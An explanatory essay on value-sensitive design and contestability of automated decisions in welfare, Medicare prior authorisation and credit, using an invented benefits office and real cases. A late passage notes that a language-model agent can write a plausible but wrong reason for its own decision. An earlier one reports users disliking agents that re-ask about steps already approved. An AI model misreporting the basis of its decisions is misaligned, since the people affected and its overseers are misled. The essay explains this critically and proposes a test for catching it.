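"Fairness" is too vague for a programmer to build or an auditor to test. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed that designers first translate a value into norms for what the system should do or be like in a particular setting, and then translate each norm into specific requirements. In Aizenberg and van den Hoven's example, the value is privacy and one norm is that people give informed consent to the use of their data. The requirement is that the system uses the data only if the person has actively opted in.

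Each lower level serves the level above it but doesn't follow from it logically. Two people who both care about privacy can reasonably disagree about whether an opt-in box protects it. Setting out the levels lets them see exactly where they disagree. For the invented office, the hierarchy might contain the following for one value held by each group.

| Invented office | Value | Norm | Requirement |
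|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | Fairness | No group of eligible people runs a much higher risk of wrongful refusal than they would with staff | The system wrongly refuses at most 5% of the eligible people in each group the office tracks |
| Staff | Accountability | Staff can explain a refusal to the client who asks about it | In monthly tests, staff find the facts and the rule behind 95% of sampled refusals within five minutes |
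| The public | Good use of public money | Benefits go to people who qualify | The system wrongly approves at most 6% of ineligible applicants |

The software meets the public's requirement exactly but fails the clients' requirement because it wrongly refuses 28% of eligible people with irregular incomes. The system would pass if the office sent those cases to staff.

Treating the 5% limit as a constraint matters when the office can't tell from the form who has an irregular income. If the office only added up harms, it would still use the software for everyone. Under the constraint, it would have to return every case to staff or change the design, and the easiest change might be to add a question to the form asking whether the applicant's pay varies from month to month.

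Meeting a requirement doesn't guarantee that the office has served the value. Staff might find the income figure behind a refusal in two minutes and still be unable to say why the software misread the payslip. The office also chooses the numbers in the table, and it could set the limit at 30% and pass without changing anything. That is a good reason to choose the limits before testing the software, together with the people they will affect.

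### Fraud control against quick payment

Requirements that are reasonable separately can conflict. Suppose clients of the invented office ask for payment within two days of approval, because the rent is due, and the finance ministry asks the office to check every applicant's stated income with employers before paying anything. The check takes two weeks, so the office can't do both.

The software approves 67,900 eligible people a year and 1,800 who don't qualify. If the check caught 1,200 of those wrongful grants, it would prevent 2,400 points of harm, at 2 points each. But it would make the 67,900 eligible people wait half a month, which causes 33,950 points of harm by the office's weights.

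The office can resolve this conflict by going back up the hierarchy from the ministry's requirement to the norm behind it. The ministry wants the check so that the office pays only people who qualify, and checking before payment is just one way to pursue that. The office could pay at once, run the check afterwards and stop the payments that shouldn't have started. If a wrongful grant would otherwise last a year, stopping it after two weeks still prevents about 2,300 of the 2,400 points without making anyone wait for payment.

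But the check will sometimes be wrong, for instance because an employer reported someone else's wages. If the software automatically stopped payments whenever a client failed the check, each mistake would take money from an eligible person, which the office counts as 20 points. It would take only 115 such mistakes among the 67,900 eligible people, about one in 590, to cancel the whole gain. The office therefore needs a constraint that no payment stops until an official has contacted the client and heard their explanation. If the check raised false alarms about 1% of eligible recipients, officials would have about 1,900 cases a year to review. At 20 minutes each, these would take roughly 630 hours, less than half of one official's year.

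Some of the conflict remains. The public loses two weeks of payments on each wrongful grant unless the office demands the money back, which could push an honest applicant into debt. Paying first also gives little protection against someone who invents an identity, collects one payment and disappears. An identity check that takes only a few minutes could come before the first payment. Redesign can reduce a conflict between values, but someone still has to decide who bears the remaining losses.

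### Designing with volunteers and users

Researchers have tried the method most often in settings where a mistake does little damage. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, applied a version of it to Wikipedia. They wanted software to match newcomers with suitable WikiProjects, self-organised groups of volunteers who work on articles about a shared topic. English Wikipedia then had about 2,000 WikiProjects and gained 38,628 registered users in an average month, according to *Value Sensitive Algorithm Design* (2018), a summary of the project.

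The first of the project's five steps was to study the people involved before choosing an algorithm. The researchers asked why newcomers join a project, why projects recruit and what Wikipedia as a whole needs. These needs can conflict, since a group may want experienced editors while the site needs somebody to welcome beginners. This was a sensible place to start, because people often reject technically sound algorithms. *Value Sensitive Algorithm Design*, a blog post about the paper (Zhu, 2018), cites studies in which both experts and laypeople resisted algorithms that predicted better than humans. However, a benefits client can't ignore a refusal the way a Wikipedia editor can ignore a bad suggestion without consequence.

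In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) gave stakeholders more control. They worked with a service that transports donated food and needed a rule for deciding who should receive each donation. Efficiency might favour a nearby recipient, while equality might favour a poorer neighbourhood further away. Each participant built a computer model of their own views on such choices, and when a donation arrived, the models voted on the participants' behalf. *WeBuildAI* reports that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and that the process improved procedural fairness.

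The invented office could use a similar method to help choose its weights. Clients could build models of how they would trade a month's delay against a risk of wrongful refusal, and the office could use those models to cast the clients' votes on the weights. But if everyone voted for the rule that suited them best, applicants with regular incomes could outvote the seasonal workers every time, so the office would still need a constraint to protect the smaller group.

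The largest recent study in this tradition, *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), concerns people who hand work to AI agents. It uses Reddit posts and comments about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and carries out tasks through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Ma, Yang and colleagues collected 1.1 million posts and comments and analysed 73,093 that described first-hand experience. A language model labelled the value at stake in each one and whether the writer described it as met, and human coders checked the labels on a sample of 400.

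Writers described the value as met in 54.6% of the posts. The figure was 67.7% when they described how well the agent had completed a task, 29.4% when they described the work of supervising it, and 10.7% when they described exposure to risk. People were happiest with controls they set once, such as a rule that nothing goes out without their approval, and with records they could read afterwards. They disliked an agent that interrupted its work to ask about steps they had already approved.

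The study also bears on the dispute over whether to rely on a list of values or ask people what they value. Twelve of Friedman's thirteen values covered only 40% of the posts. The other 60% concerned nine values that the researchers had added, such as affordability and dependability. This favours asking people, although the added values were likely to fit well because the researchers devised them for these posts.

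These findings come from people who delegate work, and say nothing directly about people whom an agent makes decisions about. If the invented office gave its cases to an agent, its managers would be in the position of the Reddit users. They might well report that the agent saved them hours and cost too much, while an applicant whom it had wrongly refused would appear nowhere in the data. (The posts also came from people who chose to write them, and one person may have written several.)

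### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to carefully design a system that affected people who had not asked for it. Dutch officials had strong reasons to be careful. An algorithm had helped the national government wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the city's attempt, drawing on documents and data that the city disclosed to journalists.

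When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit the person's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and to be right about a larger share of them.

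Smart Check did not make fully automated decisions. Officials were to check each flag, carry out any investigation and decide on the application, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms. The case is still a good test of the design method, because a wrong flag could put an innocent applicant under investigation.

The city's choices fit van de Poel's hierarchy well. The value was fairness, the norm was that no group should bear more than its share of wrongful investigations, and the requirement was that the model should wrongly flag the same percentage of applicants in each group. The designers chose a type of model people can inspect. They used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes.

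The first version of Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm failed its own test. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

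The model was unfair to people without Dutch nationality by the city's measure, in the second row, but unfair to Dutch people by the measure in the third row, because a flag against a Dutch person was more likely to be wrong. Both are reasonable measures of fairness. The city chose the one in the second row because it cared most about how the harm of needless investigations fell on different groups.

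To correct the bias, the city changed how much weight each past case had in the model's training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. This nearly equalised the rate of wrongful flags between the two groups, but the gap in the third row grew, and so did an existing bias against full-time parents.

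The city then tried the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, with little or no improvement in accuracy. In November 2023 the city ended the project, which had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

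Lighthouse Reports plausibly suggests that the model flagged too many people because its threshold was too low. More than half of the past cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A low threshold would have been easy to fix. Nobody has explained the reversed bias as convincingly.

One can read the outcome as a success for prototyping, since a limited trial exposed faults that earlier tests had missed, and the city stopped before the software could flag tens of thousands of people. But the city went back to caseworkers, who had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often, according to its own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the journalists that this was "a bit like no decision". It is hard to say which process was worse, and accounts of the trial differ. Pulitzer Center says that caseworkers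 reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model had replaced them, so the city could no longer compare the two.

### Who decides whose values count

The standard definition of a stakeholder gives designers a lot of discretion. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, test it on software that predicts for judges whether a defendant will reoffend. The owner of a private prison is a stakeholder, because harsher predictions would fill more cells, so the definition gives designers no reason to disregard the owner's wish for a harsh tool. Yet it would exclude a legislator elected by the people of Earth who lived on a planet too distant for anything here to affect them. Because the definition is so broad, designers usually concentrate on "key" stakeholders, whom they choose by their own judgment.

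One of the two fixes Ajmani and colleagues consider is for designers to count only people to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation, which would exclude the prison owner. But the thought experiment assumes that the system has no such obligation to the owner, and in a real dispute somebody would have to argue for that.

Asking which interests count may work better than asking which people count. For example, a person who makes false claims to the invented office is affected by its checks. His interest in weak checks deserves no weight, but he has as much right as anyone else not to lose money he is owed.

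The other repair is to prioritise marginalised groups. This would favour the seasonal workers at the hypothetical office and stop designers from attending only to whoever is easiest to reach. But it gives no guidance when the interests of two vulnerable groups conflict, as happened in Amsterdam when a correction that helped migrants made the model less fair to parents.

Consultation can also leave the main decision unchanged. Amsterdam presented Smart Check to its Participation Council, 15 people who included benefit recipients and their advocates. Their comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. But the council objected to the whole idea. It wrote in March 2022 that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone by algorithm was "disproportionate" and the experiment should end, but the city continued it.

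Critics call consultation that gives participants no real influence "participation-washing". People who see no result may stop taking part, which *The Right to AI* (2025) calls participation fatigue. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025), which draws partly on interviews with 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, sets out three conditions for meaningful participation: people must understand the system, be free to refuse and be able to shape the result. Each condition depends on the one before it. Welfare clients are seldom free to refuse, since refusing may mean going without the money, so their power to shape the result matters even more.

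The city's project manager, Paul de Koning, doubted that the council would ever have approved. He may be right, and an elected government doesn't have to give every advisory group a veto. But the city could have said at the start whether abandoning the project was an option, and answered the argument about proportionality in public. Some opponents would rule out such systems entirely. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government, and for agencies to stop using them in the meantime (van Trigt, 2026). Value-sensitive design can accommodate that conclusion if designers ask early enough whether any version of the system would meet the constraints, but it is much harder to reach once a team has spent years on a model.

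If Smart Check's designers had started from values to promote, such as meeting clients' needs, they might also have chosen a different project. They worked hard on the constraints for a fraud detector, but Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

The most serious objection is that value-sensitive design has no rule for settling conflicts between values. Constraints help, because they take priority over criteria, and a good redesign can make a conflict much smaller. But constraints can also conflict. For example, one group's applications may have real problems less often than another's. A model that catches the same share of problems in both groups, and wrongly flags the same share of honest applicants in both, will still be wrong more often when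 it flags someone from the group with fewer problems. No redesign can remove that conflict unless the model makes no errors.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven answer that the hierarchy gives people a structure for arguing about specific choices. That is useful, but someone still needs the authority to settle the argument. For a public benefit, the obvious body is an elected council, which can choose between two measures of fairness and answer to voters for its choice. But members of Amsterdam's city council learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start, after officials had been working on it for years.

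## Choosing which cases the system may decide alone

At the invented benefits office, wrongful refusals cause most of the software's harm. The office could therefore let the software grant benefits by itself and have officials decide every case it would otherwise refuse. Officials would examine 30,300 files a year instead of all 100,000, and the other 69,700 applicants would still get an answer at once.

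### Automatic grants and human refusals

The main reason for this division is that officials prevent more harm by reviewing refusals than by reviewing grants. About 7% of the software's refusals are wrong, and the office counts each wrongful refusal as 20 points of harm, so the expected harm is about 1.4 points per refusal. Fewer than 3% of its grants are wrong, and each wrongful grant counts as 2 points, so even a perfect reviewer would prevent only about 0.05 points of harm per grant.

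The division has weaknesses too. Officials who see only files that the software has declined to grant know its result before they start, and automation bias may lead them to confirm it. The office could mix in some unmarked files that the software would have granted, so that officials couldn't assume it had declined every file they saw. The office also needs a broad definition of refusal, because software that isn't allowed to refuse anyone can still hurt people by paying less than they claimed, ending a payment or leaving an application unanswered.

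Several US states have written a similar division into law for health insurers. Insurers often require doctors to get approval, called prior authorisation, before certain treatments, and many use software to process the requests. California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, forbids software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide that care isn't necessary, after considering the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation. Texas's SB 815, from later in 2025, bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. Arizona's HB 2175, effective July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement. All three laws leave insurers free to approve care automatically.

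Arizona's wording addresses token review, which a law requiring only a doctor's signature would allow. The wording may be hard to enforce, because a file contains little evidence of whether a doctor used independent judgement. Many patients also fall outside the state laws, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, and Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, has its own rules.

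Canada's immigration department divides visitor visa applications in much the same way. It began in 2018 with online applications from China and India, and extended the system to applications from the rest of the world in 2022. The software sorts applications by complexity and finds the simplest ones eligible without an officer's assessment. An officer still checks whether those applicants are inadmissible, for instance because of a criminal record, and assesses all the other applications in full. According to the department, the software never refuses an application or recommends a refusal. But the other applicants face a slower and stricter process, so the software can disadvantage people without refusing them if its criteria for a simple case reflect old prejudices.

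### Kinds of case that stay with people

Some cases may be unsuitable for software to decide, whatever the outcome. In 2017 Germany added section 35a to its Administrative Procedure Act. The section lets an authority fully automate a decision only if a law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgement. The Australian employment department could easily have applied a similar rule in 2022. It would have had to stop its software from cancelling payments as soon as Parliament gave officials discretion over cancellations.

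German tax law also lets taxpayers trigger a human review themselves. A tax office may assess a return automatically unless there is a reason for an official to look at it, such as an entry in the free-text field for unusual circumstances. If the invented office copied this, a seasonal worker could write that her pay varies, and an official would review her application even if the office had never thought of tracking irregular incomes. However, a free-text field only protects people who realise that their case is unusual and can explain why.

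Canada's federal government sorts systems by how much harm they could do. Its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a department to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before it uses a system. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four levels.

| Level | Likely effects | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or no impact, brief and reversible | The system |
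| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system |
| III | High, lasting and difficult to reverse | A person |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person |

Asking whether a decision can be undone is sensible, because a person can recover from a late parking permit more easily than from an eviction. But assigning a single level to a whole system is crude. The invented office uses the same software for grants and refusals, and only the refusals could make someone lose a home. Departments also fill in the questionnaire themselves, and a department that reports enough safeguards has its score lowered by 15%. This can move a system from just inside Level III to Level II, where a human decision is not required.

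An office can also exclude a group from automated decisions because the software has performed poorly on that group's cases. The invented office would do this if it sent applicants with irregular incomes to staff. A similar exclusion based on nationality would be much harder to defend, because it would make people wait longer on account of their nationality.

### Abstaining when the risk is too high

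An office can have the software decline individual cases that are too risky, instead of fixing categories in advance. This is called abstention. The standard rule comes from C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters. It compares the expected harm of each possible decision with the burden of handing the case to someone else, and picks the option with the smallest harm or burden.

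Let *p* be the chance that an applicant to the invented office is eligible.

- Refusing does harm only if the applicant is eligible, so its expected harm is 20*p*.
- Granting does harm only if the applicant is ineligible, so its expected harm is 2(1 − *p*).
- Review by an official has a cost in staff time and waiting, which the office sets at 0.5.

Refusing has a lower expected loss than review when 20*p* is below 0.5, so *p* must be below 0.025. Granting has a lower expected loss than review when 2(1 − *p*) is below 0.5, so *p* must be above 0.75. The software abstains when *p* is between those two values.

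| Chance of being eligible | Harm from refusing | Harm from granting | Cost of review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 1.98 | 0.5 | Refuse |
| 6% | 1.2 | 1.88 | 0.5 | Abstain |
| 40% | 8 | 1.2 | 0.5 | Abstain |
| 90% | 18 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Grant |

Because of the weights, the software will pay someone who has nearly a one-in-four chance of being ineligible, but it won't refuse anyone who has more than a one-in-forty chance of being eligible. If review were impossible, the software would switch from refusing to granting at *p* = 1/11, or about 0.09, where both decisions carry 1.82 points of expected harm. So if a review were weighted at more than 1.82 points, abstaining would never be worthwhile.

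This version of the rule assumes that officials don't make mistakes. Staff at the hypothetical office wrongly refuse 4% of eligible applicants and wrongly approve 5% of ineligible ones, so the total expected loss from sending them a case is 0.5 + 0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the applicant is eligible. The software should therefore refuse when *p* is below about 0.03 and grant when it is above about 0.52. Officials who make mistakes should review fewer cases, and most of the cases the software decides instead are ones where the applicant is probably eligible.

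Chow's rule also shows when it makes sense for people to review every refusal. If the software gives only a yes or a no, the office knows that 7% of the people it would refuse are eligible, but not which refusals are doubtful. Since 7% is well above the 2.5% limit, officials should review all 30,300 refusals, while the grants can stay automatic. The reviewers in the earlier example, who caught half of the wrongful refusals, saved about 0.64 points per file. This is only slightly more than the 0.5-point penalty for review, so the office could easily lose the benefit by giving officials less time.

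### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule depends on an accurate *p*. If the software puts an applicant's chance of being eligible at 2% and the true figure is 20%, it will refuse the application, and the expected harm will be 4 points instead of the 0.4 it calculated.

A check on the overall figures may not reveal the problem. Suppose the software estimates that each of 20,000 applicants to the invented office has a 2% chance of being eligible, and 400 of them turn out to be eligible. The software looks well calibrated because 400 is exactly 2% of 20,000. But 200 of those 400 are among the 1,000 applicants with irregular incomes, whose actual chance is 20%. Refusing those 1,000 people automatically causes 4,000 points of harm, compared with 500 points for reviewing them accurately.

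*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) calls the missing property within-group calibration. It notes that developers rarely test for this property, and that neural networks can be accurate and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. A language-model agent may not produce a probability unless asked for one, and the office would have to test that probability too.

Abstention can't correct this kind of error, because the software abstains only when its estimate is uncertain. Excluding the whole group does correct it, but the office has to know about the group first. Re-examining 50 randomly chosen refusals from a suspect group would usually show whether the software's estimate is wrong. If its 2% estimate were right, officials would find about one wrongful refusal, and if the true figure were 20%, they would find about ten.

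### Who waits longer

Even well-calibrated software will abstain more often for some groups than for others. Its predictions tend to be less certain for people with thin records, such as recent immigrants and people whom lenders have previously rejected. Sargeant and colleagues describe the result in consumer credit as a two-track process. Of two equally creditworthy applicants, one can get a quick decision while the other waits for a loan officer, whose judgement may differ from another officer's.

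Sargeant and colleagues argue that this can amount to unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010, even though the threshold is the same for everyone. Their article is about software that advises a human decision-maker, so abstaining means hiding the prediction from that person. They also discuss an alternative, "selective friction", in which the person sees every prediction and uncertain ones carry a yellow flag. They consider this legally safer but leave open whether it improves decisions. A yellow flag may not be enough, because people readily follow convincing but wrong advice.

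Their measure of uncertainty, Shannon entropy, also has a flaw that matters for benefits. Entropy is 0 when a prediction is certain and 1 when the two outcomes are equally likely, and it is the same for a 3% chance as for a 97% chance. An entropy limit strict enough to send the invented office's 3% applicant to an official would therefore also send the 97% applicant, although paying that person at once risks only 0.06 points of harm. Chow's rule avoids this because it takes into account the harm each error would cause.

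Whether a slower track is a disadvantage overall depends on what the official can find out. Sargeant and colleagues observe that a loan officer can't predict the future any better than the model can, so an applicant may wait longer for a decision that is no more accurate. But a benefits official can usually check whether an applicant qualifies.

Suppose the software abstains for 40% of eligible people with irregular incomes and 5% of other eligible people, so 2,000 of the 5,000 people in the first group wait a month. If those 2,000 include 1,000 of the 1,400 whom the software would have wrongly refused, and staff wrongly refuse 80 of the 2,000, the group's wrongful refusals fall from 1,400 to 480. Its total harm, including the wait, falls from 28,000 points to 11,600. The group is still eight times as likely to wait as everyone else, but the office can shorten the wait by giving the slow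 queue more staff. Cutting it to a week would remove another 1,500 points.

### Abstaining when no reviewer exists

Some services have no officials to take the difficult cases, perhaps because an organisation removed them to save money. The software can still abstain if it has an option other than granting or refusing.

When an application is incomplete, the system can ask for what is missing instead of refusing it. The office can learn little from an unreadable payslip about whether the applicant qualifies, so a refusal mostly penalizes bad paperwork. Virtix Health, which reviews treatment requests for Medicare in Washington state, warns on its form that it will turn down incomplete or illegible handwritten requests. The doctor can resubmit, but the patient has to wait. Asking for more information can also become a way to delay a decision. KFF Health News reports in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls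 Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that a radiology practice in Oklahoma complained of reviewers asking for scans that were already in the file.

The software can also grant payments provisionally. Suppose a wrongful grant at the invented office normally lasts a year and does 2 points of harm, so that one month of it does about 0.17. For the applicant with a 6% chance of being eligible, a month's provisional payment has an expected harm of 0.16, compared with 1.2 for a refusal and 1.88 for a full grant. A provisional payment only postpones the final decision, so it helps if new information is likely to arrive within the month. The office would also have to tell the applicant that the payment might stop, and not demand the money back from someone who had applied honestly.

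When a client is already receiving payments, the software can delay cutting them. It could record that a payment seems to have no basis and continue it for 30 days while it checks the employer's records again. If nothing is done during that time, the delay lets the client prepare but doesn't make the decision more accurate.

All three options need a default outcome for when time runs out, and that default determines who bears the remaining risk. Clients, including those too ill to answer a letter, bear it if the default is refusal, and the public bears it if the default is a grant.

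### Medicare's experiment with human denials

Medicare is testing a program in which software is supposed to approve requests and only people are supposed to refuse them. Since January 2026, the program, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), has used private companies and their AI tools to review requests for 13 medical services in six states. The services, which the government considers prone to waste, include steroid injections for back pain and some nerve stimulators. According to Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*, the program could affect roughly 6.4 million people. A doctor can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays.

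The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, also excludes emergency care from the program and may exempt doctors with an approval rate of at least 90% from review, according to Forvis Mazars (2025). The exemption is a sensible way to save reviewers' time, though it rewards doctors who have simple cases as well as those who are careful.

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a clinician to review a request and confirm that it fails Medicare's criteria before a company turns it down. Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* states that AI can approve requests but never deny them. But a patient can fail to get approval without a clinician judging the treatment. Companies dismiss requests that lack certain details, such as a valid Medicare number, and the guide states that nobody reviews these requests for medical necessity.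 Medicare also denies a claim if a doctor who has already treated the patient doesn't send records within 45 days.

The reviewers are also less independent than the word "clinician" may suggest, because CMS has the companies employ them. When a company denies a request, it earns a share of what Medicare saves, up to 20% according to Terzo. The contractors that normally process Medicare claims recover only the cost of their reviews. A company could increase denials without ordering them, by giving its clinicians little time to disagree with the software.

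CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out payment rules that discourage careless denials. A company gets no payment for a denial that is later overturned, and only one payment per patient for each service, however often the doctor resubmits. Since the company bears the cost of every resubmission, a careless denial may lose it money. CMS also audits decisions and reduces payments for inaccurate or late ones. But the reduction is only 5–10% for low quality scores, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued for the program's records. A company can still profit from a wrongful denial that nobody challenges.

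#### Volumes and delays

The number of requests the companies have turned down is hard to determine. EFF reports over 20,000 for two of them in the first three months. Terzo, drawing on records from the same lawsuit, gives 5,944 for two companies over three months. The difference is unexplained. EFF also reports that Virtix turned down more requests than it approved in that period. That rate is high, but it could reflect incomplete paperwork as well as unjustified denials.

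The volume of denials determines how much attention each one can get. At 20 minutes a file, 5,944 denials would take about five full-time clinicians three months, and 20,000 would take about sixteen. The clinicians would also need time for the requests they reviewed and approved. The number of clinicians who did the work isn't reported with either count.

Delays are better documented. The companies are supposed to answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient, but one request went unanswered for 83 days. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that in February, CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, and told the Arizona contractor that it had learned of no decision letters going out. Washington hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks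 for procedures they used to complete in about two. RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays* notes that those figures come from three hospital systems with a total of 16 hospitals, so they may not be typical of the six states.

A rule that only a person may refuse a request for care does little to protect patients from delays. Someone still waiting for an answer about a back injection is in as much pain as someone whose request a clinician has turned down. The rule may even make delays worse, because software can approve requests instantly while every doubtful case must wait for a limited number of clinicians. California at least recognises the problem, and bans software that delays care.

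The Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, handled missing capacity differently. About a month before the launch, it warned CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every advance request until the software was ready. The system abstained and approval was the default, so the risk fell on public money rather than on patients. But the company's online portal was still not running in early February, and in March doctors complained of waits of several weeks.

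The companies mostly blame the hurried start. Hanson reports that the New Jersey contractor said it had resolved most causes of its backlog, and that the Arizona contractor called its problems technical and unrelated to clinical review. Virtix says its average response time fell from a peak of 8.97 days to 0.51 days by the eleventh week. Yet CMS has required Virtix to submit a plan for correcting missed deadlines, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). The average can be low even when some cases are very late, and an average of finished cases leaves out those still waiting.

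#### Whether the clinicians make a difference

This evidence doesn't establish whether human review of the denials works. The enforcement action against Virtix concerned speed, not accuracy. In March CMS wrote to the company about "denial patterns that raise questions", but Hanson points out that the letters don't show that patients lost care they needed. They show that a regulator noticed problems and demanded changes, which is better oversight than the Australian job seekers had.

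CMS says licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay. EFF questions whether they have enough time and authority to override the software, according to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026). Three figures would do much to answer that question: how often clinicians approve a request that the software did not, how long they spend on each file, and how many denials in a random sample an independent doctor would reverse. In a letter published in June by the Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene (2026), members of Congress complained that CMS had released no comprehensive data on the program. The records released since then through EFF's lawsuit mostly concern deadlines, contracts and complaints.

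The program may grow before anyone has those figures. In a June 2025 planning document, CMS considered adding more urgent services, including cancer treatment and air ambulances, for which even a three-day wait could be dangerous. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. The temporary funding law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026, and a House committee has approved a bill that would end the program's funding.

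## Notice, reasons and appeal

However an organisation divides cases between software and staff, it will refuse some people who qualify. Contestability is the degree to which those people can challenge a decision and get it changed. Suppose the software at the invented benefits office swaps two digits in a woman's monthly income, recording 1,250 as 1,520, and refuses her because the limit is 1,500. To get her money, she has to learn that software refused her, find out why, correct the figure, appeal if the correction fails, and pay her rent in the meantime. People drop out at each of these steps.

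### Learning that software decided

The woman needs a notice stating that the office has refused her, that no official looked at her case, and how and by what date she can challenge the refusal. Knowing that software made the decision helps her see that an appeal would be the first time a person considered her case, and that a misread payslip is a more likely cause of the refusal than a hostile official.

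European data protection law requires organisations to tell people about significant decisions that software makes alone. Yet Rijo writes that most people discover such a decision by using their right to ask what data an organisation holds on them, and people who don't suspect a decision was made won't ask. The French households whose energy vouchers never came received no refusal to react to. An office that pays people automatically should therefore also write to those who were on last year's list but aren't on this year's.

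A notice should also mention any independent body that can hear the dispute. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, users can take a dispute with a platform to a certified outside body free of charge, and platforms must tell them so. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, complains in its *Transparency Report* (2025) that platforms keep these bodies "Europe's best-kept secret".

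### Three kinds of explanation

The office could explain its refusal in at least three ways.

| Kind of explanation | What the office would write |
|---|---|
| The rule applied | The limit is 1,500 a month, and we recorded your income as 1,520. |
| The main factors | Your income and the size of your household mattered most. |
| The smallest change that would alter the outcome | We would have approved you if your recorded income had been 20 lower. |

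The woman can see from the rule which figure to check. She can compare 1,520 with her payslip and spot the swapped digits in a minute. The list of factors is much less useful, because she already knew that income mattered and the list doesn't show that the office has hers wrong.

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change that would alter the outcome. It is most useful when a score decides the case and there is no single rule to quote. If *x* is the applicant's data, *f* the scoring formula and *t* the threshold, the software searches for the *x′* closest to *x* such that *f*(*x′*) is at least *t*.

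However, there is no neutral way to decide which counterfactual is "closest". Suppose a lender requires a score of 600 and an applicant has 580. Each extra 100 of monthly income adds 5 points, and each 1,000 of debt repaid adds 10. She could reach 600 by earning 400 more a month or by repaying 2,000, and only she knows which is easier. If the lender mentions only income, she has no reason to check the debt on her record, which may be somebody else's. The lender should therefore provide the data it used along with the counterfactual.

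Advice is no remedy if a person can't reasonably act on it. A borrower can't become ten years older, and a woman who really earned 1,520 could qualify for the benefit only by working less. Such an explanation can still be valuable as evidence for challenging the rule. If changing only an applicant's sex would change the result, she has grounds to complain of discrimination. Even practical advice can fail, because someone who changes jobs to earn more may lose points for having a new employer, or the lender may have replaced its model before she reapplies. A lender that gives such advice ought to honour it for a stated period.

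A language model can write a clear letter that gives the wrong reason for a decision. Suppose a scoring model refuses a loan mainly because of the applicant's address, and a language model then drafts the letter from the file and the result. If the file shows a large debt, the letter may cite it, because debt is a plausible reason for a refusal. The applicant pays off the debt, reapplies and is refused again. An agent can make the same mistake about its own decision, because it writes the explanation as new text.

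The lender can test an explanation by changing the fact given in the letter as the reason for refusal and running the case again, several times if the output varies. If the result is still a refusal, the letter was wrong or incomplete. Some applicants fail on two grounds, so correcting only one changes nothing, and the letter should give both. When the decision followed a fixed rule, it is safer to fill in a template with the rule and the recorded figures.

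### What the EU's Court of Justice requires

A woman in Austria, identified in court papers as CK, could not get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The company that scored her, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her little except that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The company gave her no further information, and the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, accepted that. Another Austrian court then asked the EU's highest court what the company had to tell her.

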